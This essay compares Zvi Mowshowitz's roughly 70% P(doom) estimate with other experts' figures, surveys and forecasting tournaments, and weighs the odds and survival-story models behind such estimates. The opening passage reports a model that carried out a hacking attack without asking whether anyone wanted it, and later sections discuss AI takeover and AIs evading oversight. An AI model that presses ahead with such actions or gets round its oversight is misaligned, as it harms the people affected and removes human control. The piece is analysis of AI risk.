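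Some people argued that the model was only following instructions, since it had been told to hack. Mowshowitz replied that by this standard an AI that turned the world into paperclips would be aligned, provided someone had asked it for paperclips. He called the attack an alignment failure because any reasonable mind would have stopped to ask whether anyone wanted this. When Labenz pressed him on whether the model knew that nobody did, he narrowed the claim, saying that the model had enough information to work it out and would have answered correctly if asked, but may never have considered the question. He gave no test of this explanation. The distinction matters because an AI that fails to stop and think may be easier to fix than one that thinks and goes ahead.

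The attack doesn't seem to have changed his estimate. He said that everything was going as the AI safety community had predicted, and people have little reason to change their minds over evidence they fully expected. He was surprised by how carelessly OpenAI had supervised the test, which by his own reasoning should count as bad news about prudence, but he didn't say it had raised his estimate.

The change in Mowshowitz's estimate in 2025 most plausibly came from evidence that RL harms alignment, and chip policy added some upward pressure that September. He treated the Hugging Face attack mostly as confirmation.

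### The autumn of 2026

Mowshowitz's 70% estimate from August is his latest on record, but his view of timelines has clearly reversed since September 2025. In March he already thought that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 18 November, covers many people revising their forecasts after a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The most striking revision came from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who thinks that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The post also has a section on the many sceptics.

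Shorter timelines should raise his estimate if he counted longer ones as good news. Gloomier forecasts from people like Christiano should also weaken his deference to optimists, which was holding his figure down. He still worries about America's lead, too. In *AI #197*, published on 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI would gain abilities people hadn't considered, and that the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models had no large lead. All this pushes towards 0.8, and he could well give that figure next time, though he might also find that something else had offset these changes, as he did in March.

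### How much ten points means

Because Mowshowitz limits his estimate to one digit, a move from 0.6 to 0.7 could reflect a change in his actual belief of anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 percentage points.

Moving from 60% to 70% takes only weak evidence. The odds of doom rise from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1, so the evidence has to be about 1.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A few badly behaved models could provide that. Moving from 70% to 75%, where he would start rounding up to 0.8, takes a factor of only about 1.3. His underlying estimate could therefore have moved a fair amount since April 2025 while his stated figure stayed at 70%.

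His words are more informative than his digits here, since they make the direction of the 2025 change clear even though its size isn't.

### A forecast with a deadline

In August 2026 Mowshowitz also made a guess that, unlike a P(doom), people can check. He told The Cognitive Revolution that there was about a 5% chance of a really serious biological incident within twelve months, by early August 2027. He worries most about a terrorist group or a state such as North Korea using AI to make a pathogen, then releasing it or threatening to. He thinks the first serious incident has some chance of being an actual pandemic.

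He didn't define "serious", and it isn't clear whether a threat alone would count. Investigators would also have to establish that AI had played a part, since a natural outbreak would have no bearing on his forecast.

Even with clear terms, a year without an incident would prove very little. Mowshowitz wondered whether a world with a 5% risk would look any different from one with a 0.5% risk. If someone thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, a year without an incident lowers their confidence in the 5% figure only from 50% to 49%, while an incident raises it to 91%.

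Smaller incidents probably won't help settle the question sooner. Hackers tend to start with easy targets and work up, so the danger from AI hacking becomes visible gradually. Mowshowitz expects biology to give much less warning, because a pathogen either spreads well enough to cause a disaster or it doesn't. He also thinks very few people have both the skill and the wish to make one, "possibly zero for now".

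## How the figure compares with other estimates

Mowshowitz's estimate of 70% is far above the typical AI researcher's and well below Yudkowsky's. The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions. The table therefore gives the outcome, time frame and condition for each estimate where the speaker supplied them.

| Person | Figure | Date | Outcome | Time frame | Condition |
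|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Undated | Extinction | None given | Superintelligence built with roughly today's methods |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | April 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None given | None given |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% | August 2026 | Everyone dead, or a future of almost no value | None given | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | October 2026 | Everyone dies | None given | Someone creates superintelligence |
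| Geoffrey Hinton, own impression | Above 50% | 2024 | Existential threat | None given | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, adjusted for others' views | 10–20% | 2024 | Existential threat | None given | None given |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | April 2023 | Irreversibly damaged future | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | April 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly the same 10 years | Powerful AI exists |
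| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Reports differ |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | None given |

The numbers for Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and LeCun are the ones given in lists of P(doom) values, usually without the original wording. Yudkowsky's condition comes from an essay he co-wrote in 2025, and he may not have had it in mind when he gave the number.

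### Matching the questions

Christiano split his estimate into parts, which shows how much the choice of outcome matters. He gave 15% to humans building AIs that take over, and 7% to a later takeover by AIs that those AIs build. He gave another 9% to most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% to humanity ruining its future by other means, such as a permanent dystopia. These add up to 46%, which appears in lists as 50%. His P(doom) was therefore 22% counting only AI takeover, or 46% counting all four outcomes.

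Some of that 46% covers futures that Mowshowitz might not count as doom, such as a takeover after which people live reasonably well. Christiano's figure would probably be lower under Mowshowitz's definition, so the two were further apart than "50% against 70%" suggests. But Christiano's numbers are more than three years old, and he now wants a pause, so the gap may have closed. Mowshowitz gives his estimate to one significant figure, while Christiano said his had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

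People with similar views can give very different figures when their estimates cover different periods. McGreevy (2026) reported for Fox Business that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a chance of over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade. Someone with an overall estimate near Mowshowitz's 70% could give roughly the same answer for that period. For example, one reader who commented on Christiano's estimates put his own P(doom) at 60% but the chance of extinction by 2050 at only 10%. Other people expect the danger much sooner. The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarks in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles.

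The condition on Hubinger's estimate is also uncertain. Maxwell (2026), writing for the local news site SFist, adds "without proper safeguards", which the Fox headline leaves out. If Hubinger meant his figure to apply only without such safeguards, his overall estimate is lower than that figure.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explained in 2023 that he reached about 20% by starting from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. These multiply to at least 25%, so he must have rounded down or discounted something. If human-level AI does arrive, his inputs imply a figure of 50% or more. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a similar figure in TIME (2026), writing that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Bengio's 20%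 and Irving's 50% may therefore reflect very little disagreement.

### Own impression or adjusted view

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has given two figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying "I actually think the risk is more than 50%", which is based on his own reasoning alone. He says 10–20% when he takes into account that other informed people are less worried.

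Mowshowitz's 70% and Hinton's 10–20% are both adjusted downwards for other people's optimism, so they can be compared fairly, and they are at least 50 points apart. Comparing 70% with Hinton's unadjusted figure of "above 50%" makes their views look closer than they are. Hinton seems to defer to other people far more than Mowshowitz does, but the difference can't be measured because Mowshowitz has never published his unadjusted number.

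Adjusted figures also make for a poor average. A critic of P(doom) on LessWrong illustrates this with people guessing the number of beans in a jar. If one person guesses 1,000 and another 5,000, the average is 3,000. But if the second person sees the first guess and cautiously lowers theirs to 3,000, the average falls to 2,000, because the first guess has affected both numbers. Many people on P(doom) lists know each other's views, so an average of the lists would have the same problem.

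### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean was much higher because a minority, which would have included Mowshowitz, gave very high answers. According to PauseAI, the median ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded.

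The survey is a good record of opinion in 2023. The respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out and before AI agents could do a day's programming, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

Forecasters have been more sceptical still. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to a year or so ahead. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%. The specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 12%.

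These are the strongest numbers against Mowshowitz's estimate, since they come from people with a record of accurate forecasting. But one participant later wrote that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. A superforecaster who doubted that it would could give a tiny P(doom) without thinking powerful AI was safe. The institute's 2025 follow-up suggests that such doubts were too strong. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. The miss undermines their forecasts of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous powerful AI would be, which is most of what Mowshowitz's figure depends on.

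### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build up an estimate in steps. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
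- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Doom requires all four to fail. The estimator takes the chance that the first fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on, and multiplies the four together. Cappelen and colleagues try this with several imaginary people:

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
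|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and report a P(doom) between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

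The paper concludes only that P(doom) is at least 5%. To get down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still think alignment or oversight has a 75% chance of working. A P(doom) of 70% takes far more pessimism. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, each can have only about an 8.5% chance, which is lower than the paper's pessimist allows.

The definitions match fairly well. The philosophers count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out worlds where AIs merely hold political control, and Mowshowitz apparently wouldn't count those either. Their estimate covers the next few thousand years, so a figure for this century would be lower.

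The philosophers argue that doom requires four failures, whereas Mowshowitz told Davidad that survival requires four successes. A person who gives every step a 50% chance gets a P(doom) of 6% from the philosophers' list and 94% from Mowshowitz's.

The two can be combined because Mowshowitz's steps all describe what the alignment story would require. If the alignment fan used his list for that story and gave each step a 50% chance, the story's chance would fall from 50% to about 6%, and P(doom) would rise from 21.6% to about 40%. That is still well short of 70%, because a ban, a technical barrier or good oversight could still save humanity. To get to 70%, Mowshowitz also has to be pessimistic about those. He is pessimistic about oversight because he expects a capable AI to find whatever the safeguards miss, and he thinks stopping development is possible but unlikely.

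The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not be the only ones. For instance, there might be many superhuman AIs, with the well-behaved ones restraining the rest. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt it is far too high. By contrast, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that for someone with no view either way, the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which is roughly the difference between a bet with known odds and one without. The inputs here are clearly uncertain in this sense, so the multiplication is best used to find which step two people disagree about.

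### The distance in odds

Percentages are a poor guide to how far apart two beliefs are. Odds are better, because new evidence multiplies them. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. To move from one to the other, the odds have to grow by this factor:

(3/2) ÷ (1/19) = 28.5

To reach 60%, a researcher at the survey's median would therefore need evidence about 28 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Five independent signs, each twice as likely if doom is coming, would be slightly more than enough. Moving from 60% to 70% requires a factor of only about 1.6, which is less than one such sign provides.

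The odds at Mowshowitz's 70% are about 44 times the odds at 5%, the median researcher's estimate in 2023. The odds at 95% are only about 8 times his, so by ratio of odds he is much closer to someone at 95% than to the median researcher. But if Yudkowsky's "above 95%" means 99%, Yudkowsky's odds are 42 times Mowshowitz's, and Mowshowitz is about halfway between Yudkowsky and the median researcher.

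Mowshowitz and the researchers had mostly the same public information, so the 44-fold difference between their estimates is unlikely to come from evidence that only one side has seen. They probably started with different prior probabilities or interpret the same facts differently. Another test in which a model misbehaves would not resolve either disagreement.

### What people recommend

People with a higher P(doom) often don't want stronger measures than people with a lower one. Mowshowitz, at 70%, favours incremental steps and has not joined PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, has a P(doom) of about 40% and says the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Irving, at 50%, wants to pause AI development now. Amodei, at 25%, runs one of the companies building the most advanced systems.

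Yudkowsky does fit the pattern. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and says a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. On that view, a modest safety rule accomplishes almost nothing because it leaves the world on the same path. Mowshowitz gives the world a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe as things are, which a failed drastic measure could reduce and small improvements could increase. This is consistent with his 2023 comment to Labenz that drastic action starts to make sense when P(doom) is in the nineties.

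Irving's and Meindertsma's positions are evidence against that threshold, since both want a halt at a lower figure than Mowshowitz's. The disagreement seems to be over whether a pause is achievable and what its downsides would be, and P(doom) measures neither. Irving's argument for a pause doesn't need a precise figure. His 50% reflects several basic disputes about AI that remain open, and he thinks they will stay open until it is too late to change course.

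Small changes in risk can also matter whatever the starting level. Gowers calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. That number is the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 70%. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be.

### Whether the number is worth asking for

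Isaac King, a writer on forecasting, argued in early 2024 that people worried about AI should stop using the term P(doom). He thinks it is vague and persuades nobody, because most people find explicit probabilities odd, and attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easy to dismiss. He would rather get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. He also thinks a high P(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which distorts the estimates and lets opponents treat everyone who gives one as a single faction.

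In 2008, before P(doom) became popular, Yudkowsky advised against turning a non-numerical judgement into something that looks like a numerical probability. He prefers to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. LessWrong readers replied that this question leaves unclear whose policy is meant, and that real policies reduce a risk without eliminating it.

The LessWrong critic who used the jar-of-beans example adds that a forecast can hide an assumption about what people will choose to do. Some people give a low P(doom) because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down, but others hear the low number and conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. The critic would rather ask what changed someone's mind. A pessimist might go from 99% to 90% after learning of a promising alignment technique. Although 90% still sounds terrible, the odds of doom have fallen by a factor of 11,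 and the critic finds the reason for that change more useful than the number itself.

When Mowshowitz argued with this critic at a conference, he accepted that the term "P(doom)" is vague but defended it as catchy enough to make people think about a risk they would otherwise ignore. He also asked whether putting probabilities on elections was bad too. The comparison is imperfect because P(doom) usually has neither the date nor the agreed result that an election has.

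Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast *Doom Debates* for a P(doom), has the more careful defence. He says more than a third of his guests either won't accept the question or give an answer outside 10–90%, and he thinks their policy views often follow from that. When Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, their disagreement became much clearer to Shapira once Tegmark said above 90% and Ball said below 0.1%. He thinks the question yields about one bit of information, enough to separate people who take the danger seriously from people who are confident either way. He concedes that among people who already agree on 10–90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. By that standard, it makes no difference whether Mowshowitz's figure is 60% or 70%.
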